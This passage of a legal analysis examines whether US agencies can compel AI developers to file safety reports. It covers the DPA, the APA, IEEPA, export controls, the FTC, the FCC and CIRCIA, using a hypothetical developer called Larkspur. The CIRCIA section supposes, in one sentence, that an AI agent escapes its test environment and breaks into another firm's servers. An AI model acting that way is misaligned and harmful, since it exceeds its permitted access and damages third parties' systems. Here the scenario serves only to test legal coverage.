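Larkspur would sue BIS and the Secretary of Commerce rather than the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), a census case, the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the APA, so nobody can use that statute to challenge the President's own actions. Judges are also very reluctant to issue orders directly to a president. They rarely need to, because an order against the officials who collect the reports has the same practical effect. The steel companies likewise sued Secretary Sawyer rather than President Truman in 1952.

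The government might still argue that the President made the real decision. It would cite *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to stop the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard. The Supreme Court held that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the President's discretion. It also held that a president who exceeds his statutory authority does not automatically violate the Constitution, so a challenger cannot avoid the first holding just by calling a statutory claim constitutional.

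*Dalton* helps the government because section 705 contains the words "in his discretion." But the base-closing law in *Dalton* let the President accept or reject a list of closures for any reason, while section 705 lets him use his discretion only for purposes that a court can interpret.

A more serious difficulty for APA review is that section 705 gives the power to the President, who has delegated it to Commerce. In 2009 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., refused to review a State Department permit for the Keystone oil pipeline under the APA, because the department was exercising the President's power. In 2017 a federal judge in Montana took the opposite view in a case about the related Keystone XL pipeline. Larkspur would have a stronger case than the pipelines' opponents did, because the President claimed the permit power under the Constitution, whereas the reporting power comes from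 an act of Congress that also sets out a procedure for regulations. Larkspur would probably get APA review, but the government has a respectable argument against it.

### What the APA offers, and what is left without it

The DPA's exemption from sections 551 to 559 of the APA leaves court review in place. However, section 701, which opens the review provisions, takes its definition of "agency action" from section 551, so the government could argue that the exemption removes that definition and therefore the right to review. A court would probably reject that argument because Congress narrowed the exemption in 1992, as the amendment note in the U.S. Code shows.

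Under section 706 of the APA, a court must "set aside" agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, is arbitrary, or ignores a required procedure. Larkspur would mainly argue that section 705 of the DPA does not cover some or all of the questions. It could also argue that BIS gave no good reason for demanding reports every quarter, or that BIS did not answer a comment disputing its authority, though the DPA's rulemaking procedure required it to.

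A developer challenging a survey letter could also cite section 555 of the APA, which forbids an agency to require a report "except as authorized by law". The DPA exempts only a "regulation" from that section, and a letter is arguably not one. The central question would still be what section 705 of the DPA authorizes, but the government would find it harder to argue that Congress left such demands outside the APA.

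If the judge decided that the APA did not apply, Larkspur would have to rely on an ultra vires claim, a claim that an official acted beyond the power the law gives. The Supreme Court made such claims very difficult to win in *NRC v. Texas* (June 2025). Texas and a landowner had challenged a federal license to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The Court held, six to three, that they could not use the normal route for review because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding, and it refused to let them use an ultra vires claim instead.

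According to the Court, an ultra vires claim can succeed only if the agency has acted "entirely in excess of its delegated powers" and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. It is also unavailable if the law provides another adequate way to get into court. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the opinion, compared such a claim to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

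Larkspur's main argument would probably fail this test. Section 705 expressly allows reports, and nothing in the DPA prohibits questions about safety. Under the APA, Larkspur could win by showing that BIS had misread the statute, whereas an ultra vires claim requires a much more blatant error. Larkspur might have a chance if BIS had ignored the conditions in section 705, such as the requirement that an official first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry. Larkspur could then challenge an open-ended set of questions, but a carefully defined inquiry into biological risks might survive even if it relied on a strained reading of the Act.

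### From the first hearing to judgment

Larkspur would immediately ask for temporary protection, because its answers are due on 31 May and a full case could take a year or more. A temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days, and a judge can usually extend it once for the same period. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. To get either, Larkspur would have to show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favor temporary protection.

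Where Larkspur sues could affect the result. It could choose Washington or its home district, and an association might have other options. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, often treats compliance costs as irreparable harm because a company cannot recover them from the government. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has said that ordinary compliance costs typically do not qualify. Larkspur could also argue that revealing a trade secret is irreparable because a court cannot make officials forget it, though section 705's confidentiality rule weakens that argument.

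The government would argue that delay endangers national security. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, even though the sonar might harm whales, because it gave great weight to the Navy's need for realistic exercises. The government could argue this more convincingly about a report on a known threat to a defense system than about a routine quarterly one.

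If the case continued, the judge would usually decide it without a trial, based on the documents BIS had relied on for its decision. The judge could uphold some questions and strike down others. For example, Larkspur might still have to disclose its planned training runs but not its tests for biological weapons risks.

The judge might also be unable to protect other developers. On 27 June 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, a case about nationwide injunctions against President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. If Larkspur won an injunction, its competitors would therefore still have to report unless they also sued, joined a class action, or belonged to an association that had sued for them.

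The Court left open whether the words "set aside" in the APA let a judge cancel a rule for everyone. Judges have long read them that way, so Larkspur would ask for that remedy. The remedy would not be available on an ultra vires claim, which makes the dispute over APA review more important. Still, *CASA* matters less here than it would if thousands of people were affected, because a dozen large companies can easily each sue.

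Either side could appeal. If the DPA expired or a new president withdrew the order during the appeal, the court would probably dismiss the case as moot because it would have nothing left to prevent.

### Refusing to answer

Larkspur could avoid the cost of suing by ignoring the questions. The government would then have to go to court to enforce its demand, and an injunction would worry Larkspur more than the DPA's small fine. The statute's enforcement section would let the government bring a civil case wherever Larkspur does business. Under the same section, no court may order the United States to pay costs in a proceeding under the Act.

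Larkspur could raise its doubts about section 705 as a defense, but courts are usually lenient toward official demands for information. In the leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports on how they were complying with an earlier order about their pricing and other practices. The producers refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the commission. Justice Robert Jackson wrote the opinion, two years before his famous warning about presidential power in the steel case.

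Under *Morton Salt*, a demand is lawful if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and seeks "reasonably relevant" information. The agency does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Jackson wrote that it could investigate even out of "official curiosity" to check that companies were obeying the law. The case is especially useful to BIS because it involved a demand for written reports, not just a search through existing records.

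BIS would easily satisfy most of this test. Questions about a planned training run are precise, and almost any safety result could be relevant to whether military suppliers should use a model. Larkspur would have to focus on whether BIS has the authority to demand the information. *Morton Salt* still requires that authority, and it differs from Larkspur's case because the commission was checking compliance with an order it clearly had power to issue.

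The government would reply that courts often put off disputes about authority until after the company has handed over its records. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe manufacturer refused to give the Labor Secretary payroll records from plants that it said were outside her authority. The Supreme Court enforced her subpoena and let her decide first whether the law covered the plants. The company could dispute her conclusion if she later brought a case against it. Larkspur has a good answer, which is that there might be no later case. Its only duty is to report, so a court that postponed the question of authority until after Larkspur reported might never decide it.

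Refusal also risks a criminal penalty. The penalty applies only to willful violations, but Larkspur would know that it was disobeying, and a sincere belief that BIS lacked authority might not be a defense. Suing first avoids much of this risk, especially if the judge suspends the deadline.

Larkspur could also answer under protest while it sued. Section 707 of the DPA protects a company from damages and penalties that result from obeying a rule, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. If Larkspur's answers broke a promise of secrecy to a customer, for example, the section would probably protect it from the customer's claim. The section does not protect a company that refuses to answer because it expects a court to strike down the rule.

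### Claims that companies usually add

**Paperwork.** The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it collects information from ten or more people or firms. The government cannot punish anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid control number, and a company can raise that defense at any stage. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS planned to use the control number it already had for its industrial surveys. Larkspur could argue that a permanent program of AI safety reports was too different from those surveys and needed its own approval. BIS would answer that the budget office had approved a broad range of surveys and that the 5,000 extra hours of work did not change its overall estimate. The PRA also bars courts from reviewing the budget office's approval of a collection contained in a rule. A letter to fewer than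 ten companies might avoid the Act, but the budget office's regulations presume that the Act applies to a survey of all or most of an industry.

**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated it by making online businesses assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful material. Larkspur could raise the same objection if it were required to give an opinion on its model's dangers. The government would answer that it routinely requires companies to report facts, as on a tax return, and that BIS wanted confidential answers, not a public warning. That answer is strong for existing test results but weaker if BIS demands a new assessment of what a model might do to society.

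**Unreasonable search.** The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required home-rental platforms, including Airbnb, to hand over detailed data about their hosts every month. Larkspur could argue that its quarterly reports are similar, because they continue whether or not BIS suspects anything. The government would rely on *Morton Salt* and point out that BIS was asking a company about its own products, not collecting data on thousands of its customers. It would add that the company had 30 days in which it could go to court. Larkspur's claim would be stronger if officials wanted to enter a data center, because the Supreme Court generally requires a warrant to inspect a workplace without the owner's consent.

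**Trade secrets.** In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. Larkspur's answers could reveal training methods or security weaknesses. The government would respond that section 705 forbids officials to publish confidential answers and that merely collecting a secret does not take it from its owner. Even if an official leaked the answers, the normal remedy would be compensation, so this claim would probably not stop the survey.

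### How cryptocurrency miners stopped a federal survey

Bitcoin miners use a great deal of electricity to run computers that compete to process transactions. On 24 January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical arm of the Energy Department, asked the White House budget office for emergency approval to survey them. The budget office approved the request on 26 January. The survey covered 82 companies, according to *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey* (Rowe, 2024). Their first answers were due on 23 February, with more due on the last Friday of every month.

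The PRA normally requires an agency to invite public comment before it collects information. The agency can use a faster procedure in some cases, such as when its head finds that the normal one is reasonably likely to cause public harm. The EIA pointed to the rising price of Bitcoin, which might encourage more mining, and a cold spell that had increased demand for electricity. The miners replied that they are among the first customers to cut their use in cold weather, according to Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024).

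There were good reasons to collect the data, but they do not explain why the EIA could not wait for comments. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, said that Bitcoin mining had already raised prices and made the Texas grid less reliable. But in its own announcement, quoted by the American Public Power Association, the EIA said that the survey would "better inform planning decisions and educate the public".

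On 22 February the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued the Energy Department, the EIA, the budget office and their heads in federal court in Waco, Texas. They brought their main claims under the PRA and the APA and asked for a temporary restraining order. The EIA promised not to enforce the survey or share any answers through 22 March, but Judge Alan Albright was not satisfied, partly because the promise did not bind the other defendants.

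Albright granted the restraining order on 23 February, the day of the first deadline. The EIA had estimated that the form would take 30 minutes, but the plaintiffs said they had already spent more than 40 hours on it. Albright called the official estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading" in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2024). He found that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm from costs they could not recover, and that the threat of enforcement remained. He also found that they were likely to win, because the EIA's facts fell "far short" of justifying emergency approval.

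The order barred the defendants from making the plaintiffs or the association's members respond. It also required the defendants to keep the data they already had separate and not share it. Finally, it barred them from "collecting data required by the Survey", without limiting that ban to the plaintiffs. Read literally, the ban stopped the survey for the whole industry. After *CASA*, a judge would have to justify protection that broad.

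The EIA quickly withdrew the emergency survey, on 26 February, and the budget office approved the withdrawal the same day. The parties' *Notice of Agreement* (2024), filed on 1 March, required the EIA to destroy all the answers it had received and any that arrived later. If it still wanted to survey miners, it had to publish a new notice, take comments for 60 days and follow the normal approval process. The government admitted no wrongdoing but paid $2,199.45 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs. (Baker McKenzie mistakenly says that the plaintiffs paid.) The miners kept the right to challenge any future survey.

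The same day, Albright denied the request for a preliminary injunction as moot, stayed the case and closed it administratively (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). He never made a final ruling on whether the survey was lawful. The EIA told Fortune (2024) that it still hoped to work with mining companies to inform the public about their energy use.

The case shows how fast a well-prepared industry can stop a survey, but it would be only partly useful to an AI developer.

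| | Miners' survey | Proposed AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 82 | Between zero and 15, by BIS's estimate |
| Frequency | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Government's estimate of the work | 30 minutes to complete the form | 5,000 hours a year for all companies |
| Budget office approval | New emergency approval | Existing approval for industrial surveys |
| Public comment | Started after the survey was approved | 30 days before a final rule |
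| Main weakness | No convincing emergency | Doubtful authority for some questions |

Larkspur could use Albright's reasoning about irreparable harm. If 40 hours of work can qualify, the 333 hours a year that BIS's estimate implies for each of 15 companies should too, at least in Texas. The main ground of his decision would help much less, because BIS did not rely on an emergency. A procedural victory might also not last, since the EIA could start again with a proper comment period. But a ruling that section 705 does not cover safety tests would stop BIS from asking for them under that section, whatever procedure it followed.

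### Did anyone sue over Executive Order 14110?

No known lawsuit has challenged the reporting requirement itself, but the Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued for records about it. The foundation, which had criticized the order as an abuse of emergency powers, requested the records from Commerce and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2023 under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for records showing the statutory authority for section 4.2 and for officials' emails about AI and the DPA.

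Commerce acknowledged the request the next day and gave itself ten extra working days. It also declined to search the files of officials supervising the AI requirements unless the foundation gave their names or job titles. By January neither agency had produced any records. On 10 January the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) filed a complaint in Washington asking the court to make both agencies process the requests and release whatever the law did not exempt.

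The foundation plainly objected to the order on grounds of legal authority, saying that it appeared to claim "novel authority" over companies that might have no government contracts (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024). But its only legal claim was that the agencies had mishandled its requests, so the judge would have had no reason to decide whether section 705 covered the reports, even if every document were ordered released. There is no sign of a published decision in the case. Protect Democracy (2026) took the same approach in a complaint seeking records about federal reviews of AI models.

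The foundation continued to oppose the requirement after BIS proposed its permanent rule. On 7 October 2024 it filed a formal comment calling for BIS to withdraw the proposal, according to Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act* page. It raised the objection that the main business associations left out of their comments. But it was not an AI developer, and disagreeing with a rule does not give an organization standing to challenge it.

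The developers that probably had standing had little reason to sue over a single confidential survey, and suing might have hurt their relationship with BIS. A lawsuit would also have drawn attention to what they were unwilling to tell the government about the dangers of their products. They might have been more willing to fight a permanent duty to report, but BIS never finished the rule that would have created one.

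President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the main thing a court could have blocked. A company that had answered the survey might still have asked a judge to make BIS return or destroy its answers. In *Church of Scientology v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a court could still hear a dispute over tapes already handed to the tax authorities because it could order their return. No AI developer is known to have tried this, and BIS has not said whether it kept the answers.

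## Could another federal law support mandatory AI reporting?

Several other laws let the government demand information from AI companies, but none plainly lets the President require ongoing safety reports from every large developer, as Executive Order 14110 sought to do. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act comes closest. It covers most companies and almost any business practice, and it expressly allows annual reports, but it gives this power to the commission, not the President. The other laws apply only when a foreign transaction, an export, a communications network, a cyberattack, a defense program or a government contract is involved.

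### IEEPA and the foreign customers of cloud companies

IEEPA mentions reports as plainly as section 705 of the DPA does. According to the U.S. Code (1996), when the President uses IEEPA's powers over foreign-linked transactions, he may require any person "to furnish under oath, in the form of reports or otherwise, complete information" about them. The clause covers transactions before, during or after completion, so he can require information about planned ones. The 2026 tariff ruling does little to weaken this reporting power, because that case concerned a power that IEEPA does not mention.

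The Treasury Department, which runs most American sanctions programs, has long used the clause to impose a standing duty to report. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2004), every person must file reports under oath "from time to time and at any time" officials require them. IEEPA's penalties are also much heavier than the DPA's, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation.

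In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to use IEEPA for AI, as section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 required. Under the proposal, American companies that rent out computing power over the internet would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell Commerce, within 15 days, when they knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce would have set the technical conditions for a model to count.

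If a company in Seoul rented 20,000 chips from an American cloud provider for such a training run, the provider would have had to report the customer and the run. But if Larkspur, the imaginary developer, trained the same model in its own data center in Ohio, the proposed rule would not have required a report. Because several of the largest developers are American, the proposal left out much of what the government wanted to know.

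The trade group NetChoice (2024) opposed the proposal in comments dated 22 April. It argued that the reporting rule would discourage investment and amount to a "de facto approval process" for large models, although the rule would not have let Commerce approve or block anything. It also argued that the identity checks would drive customers to foreign cloud companies and that the reports could themselves create security risks. Losing customers to foreign companies would be a real problem for the policy, because the government would completely lose track of any developer that moved.

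NetChoice did not dispute that IEEPA authorizes such reports. It objected to the facts the government would ask for, arguing that training a large model is not suspicious in itself. It accepted some reporting as reasonable, and even suggested that cloud companies should report known or suspected malicious activity, whether or not it involved AI.

IEEPA covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", so it would reach Larkspur's own training run only if there were a foreign interest in it. Courts have read those words broadly in sanctions cases. If a foreign fund owned shares in Larkspur, the government might claim that the statute covered the whole company. A court would probably resist that reading, since it would bring in nearly every large American company. Foreign users' accounts would be a more natural subject for reports, but those reports would not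 have to include tests that Larkspur ran before it had any users.

The President must also declare an emergency over a threat that comes, in whole or substantial part, from outside the United States. He can easily cite foreign hackers as such a threat, but an accident inside an American laboratory would not meet the requirement.

IEEPA also bars the President from regulating the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A cloud company could argue that model weights or a model's outputs are informational materials too. The argument is weaker against a reporting duty than against a ban, because a customer subject to reporting could still train the model and send the results abroad.

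Commerce is not known to have finished the cloud rule. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction about AI training, but the identity checks come from an earlier order, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. He could restore the AI reporting requirement without Congress, as long as it covered only foreign customers.

### The Export Control Reform Act

BIS controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act has no expiry date and does not require an emergency. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce may require American and foreign persons to provide any information "necessary to carry out" the export control provisions. The Act's enforcement section also allows the Secretary to obtain records and other information from anyone subject to those provisions, and to issue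 subpoenas.

This wording is in one respect narrower than section 705, because it leaves out "or appropriate" and does not mention discretion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used these powers in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS announced the rule on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. It took effect on 19 November, with comments due by 19 January 2027.

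The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks that buyers there are more likely than usual to divert chips to prohibited users. A supplier does not need the license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, but must then report its shipments every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the contents of the report:

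- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product, its export classification and its computing power;
- the quantity and the date.

The report is due on the first business day of the following month. The supplier files it, not the American company that receives the chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says in its summary that recipients "must report monthly", but its fuller explanation puts the duty on the exporter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) also put it on the exporter. An AI developer may therefore appear in these reports without filing one, unless it ships servers to its own foreign data center.

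These monthly reports have a firm legal basis. They concern physical shipments of controlled goods, the subject of ECRA, and a supplier that does not want to report can apply for a license instead. BIS has long required reports on some other exports, such as thermal imaging cameras. But the government learns from the monthly reports only where the chips went, and nothing about the models trained on them.

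**The dispute over remote access.** Another part of the rule has a weaker legal basis. It requires a license to supply chips to any foreign data center that will give more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data center takes on such a customer later, its operator also needs a license, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

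The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's speed adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. If each chip has a theoretical speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that triggered a report under the 2023 order. The export rule therefore applies at a much smaller scale than the order did, but only where the foreign customers it lists are involved.

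WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether ECRA covers all of this. The statute lets BIS regulate the export, reexport and "in-country transfer" of items. A Chinese company that rents computing time from a data center in Norway receives no item, since the chips stay in Norway. BIS itself used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology".

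BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expressly given it this power, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale infers that BIS apparently thought it needed a change in the law. BIS's support for the bill damages the case that it already had the power, but is not conclusive, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and treats a change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. This reading is easier to defend when the operator hands over a whole cluster for one customer's use than when it rents out time on shared machines. BIS is also claiming the power to forbid companies from providing a service without a license, which goes further than the 2023 order, which required only reporting.

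The doubt does extend to one new report. The license requirement for data centers exempts computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products on a shopping site, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. According to Katten, the supplier must disclose details including the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks on the customer. If BIS has no power to require the license, it has little basis for demanding a report in exchange for an exemption.

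BIS is also pressing companies to report on themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's claim that an older rule "is not, and has never been limited" to direct shipments, and that it already covered data centers where a restricted company used more than half the computing power. BIS says companies that broke the older rule should submit a "voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as contestable. A company that read the older rule differently must now either report conduct it thought lawful or risk BIS discovering it.

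**Could BIS ask about safety tests?** ECRA exists partly to keep dangerous technology away from foreign governments and weapons programs, and BIS has to decide which technology belongs on its control list. A test showing that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon is plainly relevant to whether its developer should be free to send the weights abroad. This is the best argument for using ECRA on domestic developers, and the DPA supports no equally strong one.

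In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. BIS would now find it harder to argue that it needs test results to administer that control, but it could argue that it needs them to decide whether to bring the control back.

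Even then, ECRA would support a study of particular models better than permanent supervision of the industry. A developer that neither exported its weights nor gave foreign nationals access to them would question whether its internal tests were "necessary" to export control. Reports on accidents at American companies would be even harder to justify, unless the accident exposed controlled technology to foreigners.

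Export rules are largely exempt from court review because Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA from most of the APA, including sections 701 to 706, which provide for that review. The DPA's narrower exemption leaves court review in place. ECRA's exemption also removes the duty to take comments in advance, which is how BIS could put its November rule into force on the day of publication.

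The exemption is older than ECRA. In a 1991 recommendation, ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, described the same exemption in the 1979 export statute. ACUS said that licensing decisions were final and unreviewable, and that companies could not get judicial review of the agency's rules.

Courts have not treated the exemption as total. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a criminal case under the 1979 statute, the Ninth Circuit said that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their authority (ultra vires claims). But an ultra vires claim now has to meet the very demanding test in *NRC v. Texas*. A company challenging the remote-access rule would have to show a blatant violation of ECRA, not just that BIS had read "transfer" too broadly. The company could raise that argument more easily as a defense if BIS sought a civil penalty,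 because the exemption does not cover the hearing that ECRA requires before BIS can impose one.

An administration might therefore prefer export law even where it fits AI reporting badly. If BIS had issued its 2024 reporting proposal under ECRA, Larkspur could not have asked a judge to review the proposal under the APA, and the *Loper Bright* ruling, which rests on section 706 of the APA, would have helped Larkspur less.

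Congress added some limits. The President must notify two congressional committees before changing the export regulations, and BIS must design its reporting requirements to keep costs as low as effective enforcement allows. The Act's enforcement section also exempts reports from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing them is in the national interest, though congressional committees can obtain them. Companies might welcome this confidentiality. In 2024, trade associations asked BIS for a similar exemption from the Freedom of Information Act.

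### Section 6(b) of the FTC Act

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal law on competition and consumer protection. Section 6(b) of its statute (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets it order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or to answer specific questions in writing, about their organization, business, conduct, practices and management. These orders do not require a suspected violation, an emergency or a connection to defense.

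Courts have upheld this power several times, including in *Morton Salt*, where the order to the salt producers relied on section 6(b). In the 1970s the FTC went further and required about 450 of the country's largest manufacturers to file annual financial reports for each line of business. The companies sued, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the program in 1978. There is no comparable precedent for recurring reports under section 705 of the DPA.

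The FTC began using section 6(b) on large AI developers on 25 January 2024, the day before BIS issued its own survey. It ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain the investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. The FTC's questions were about competition, not safety, although it did ask how the partnerships affected decisions about product releases.

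In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The FTC was thus requiring AI companies to describe their safety tests eight months after President Trump revoked the executive order that relied on the DPA. No company is known to have challenged either set of orders in court.

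On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC may be using section 6(b), but when it suspects that a company has broken the law, it normally uses a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. Either would require the companies to answer, but an investigation or a single round of questions does not create a permanent duty to report.

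The FTC could probably also ask about some national security risks. If a developer tells customers that its model will not help anyone make a weapon, the developer's test results bear on whether that claim is deceptive. The connection is weaker if the company has made no public claim, or if it is testing a model it does not plan to release. A court applying *Morton Salt* would ask whether the inquiry was within the FTC's authority, and the company could argue that Congress did not create a consumer protection agency to assess military threats.

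The FTC might go further and order a company to file an incident report whenever a certain kind of accident occurs. Section 6(b) allows "special" reports, and its text does not rule this out, but the FTC has mostly used the section to study what companies have already done. The annual manufacturing reports are good precedent for reporting on a fixed schedule, but they offer little support for a duty to notify the government within hours.

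Section 6(b) also has practical limits. It excludes banks and common carriers such as telephone companies, and the FTC Act does not cover most genuine nonprofits, so a university laboratory might not have to report. The FTC sent one set of AI orders to five companies and another to seven, which kept it below the PRA's threshold of ten. A standing program for the whole industry might need approval from the White House budget office. A company that fails to report has 30 days after formal notice before a penalty of a few hundred dollars a day begins, although the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

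The White House might not be able to use the answers as it wished. The FTC can share confidential information with law enforcement agencies, but only for law enforcement purposes. A Pentagon office planning for AI-assisted attacks might not qualify. The President would also need the commissioners to vote for the orders, which would be a large obstacle only if they disagreed with him.

### The Communications Act and the FCC

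The December 2025 order that threatened to withhold broadband money from some states also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC regulates telephone, radio, television and cable services. The order did not itself impose a standard or say which part of the Communications Act of 1934 would authorize one.

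State attorneys general replied that the FCC has no such power, and the text of the Act supports them. The Act lets the FCC require annual reports from carriers, which are companies that transmit other people's communications for the public. An AI developer does not become a carrier just because customers reach its model through the internet. The FCC does have experience running an incident-reporting system, because it requires carriers to report serious network outages, often within two hours of discovering them.

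Recent case law weakens the argument for FCC authority. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules because it found that broadband companies provide an "information service", which the FCC may regulate only lightly, and not a telecommunications service. A company whose chatbot runs over a broadband connection has an even stronger argument than the broadband company that it is not a telecommunications carrier.

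The FCC could fall back on its general power to take steps that help it carry out its other duties. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC must tie such steps to a specific statutory responsibility and cannot rely on congressional statements of policy. The same court had ruled in 2005 that the FCC could not dictate the design of television sets in order to prevent copying after a broadcast ended. Both decisions would count against a general reporting standard for AI models.

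A narrower rule could survive a court challenge. In February 2024 the FCC decided that calls using AI-generated voices fall under the existing law on robocalls, and it could probably require some records about those calls. It might also ask carriers how they use AI to run their networks. Neither measure would make developers report on their most capable models.

The FCC is not known to have adopted a reporting standard for AI models. Its deadline under the December 2025 order depended on the Commerce Department first publishing a list of objectionable state laws, and the FCC proceeding would only consider whether a standard was desirable. The order therefore does not require developers to report to the FCC.

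### The 2022 law on cyber incidents

In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It is the only law discussed here that Congress wrote specifically to make private companies report incidents soon after they happen. A covered organization must tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA can subpoena an organization that fails to report.

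These duties do not begin until CISA issues a final rule that defines who must report and what counts as serious. In April 2024 it proposed a rule that it expected to cover more than 300,000 organizations. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. No final rule is known to have followed.

CIRCIA does not mention AI developers, but the rule proposed under it would probably cover the largest ones. The rule would apply to organizations in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, if they exceed the federal size limit for a small business. It would also cover some smaller companies, including those that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. A small AI laboratory with no government customers might not be covered.

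The more serious limit is that a company must report only events that compromise a computer system. If hackers stole Larkspur's model weights, the theft would almost certainly qualify, because it would be a major loss of confidential data. But Larkspur would not have to report a test showing that its model could help to make a biological weapon.

An accident with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, is a harder case. Suppose Larkspur's agent escapes from a test environment and breaks into another company's servers. The victim would have to report the intrusion if it was a covered organization. Larkspur might not have to, because its own systems still worked and it had lost no data. In that case, the government would hear about the accident only from the victim, which would know less than Larkspur about the cause.

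CISA could narrow that gap a little by defining a serious incident broadly, but it could not turn CIRCIA into a general AI safety law, because the Act is about threats to information systems. CIRCIA also restricts regulators from using information obtained solely through these reports to take action against the company that reported. This restriction encourages candor but makes the reports less useful for enforcement.

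### A close copy of section 705 in defense law

*Data collection authority of President* (10 U.S.C. 4818) repeats much of section 705 almost word for word, including the grant of discretion to the President and the condition on the scope of an inquiry.

The difference is that the President must need the information to administer certain chapters of the law on the armed forces, which deal with the defense industrial base and include programs for technology with both civilian and military uses. The power does not depend on Congress renewing the DPA, so it could matter if the Act expires in December 2026.

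BIS could have made much the same argument under this section as it did under the DPA, and it would have met the same objections. The government would also have to name a program in those chapters that the answers would help it run. No administration is known to have used this section on an AI developer.

### Conditions in federal contracts

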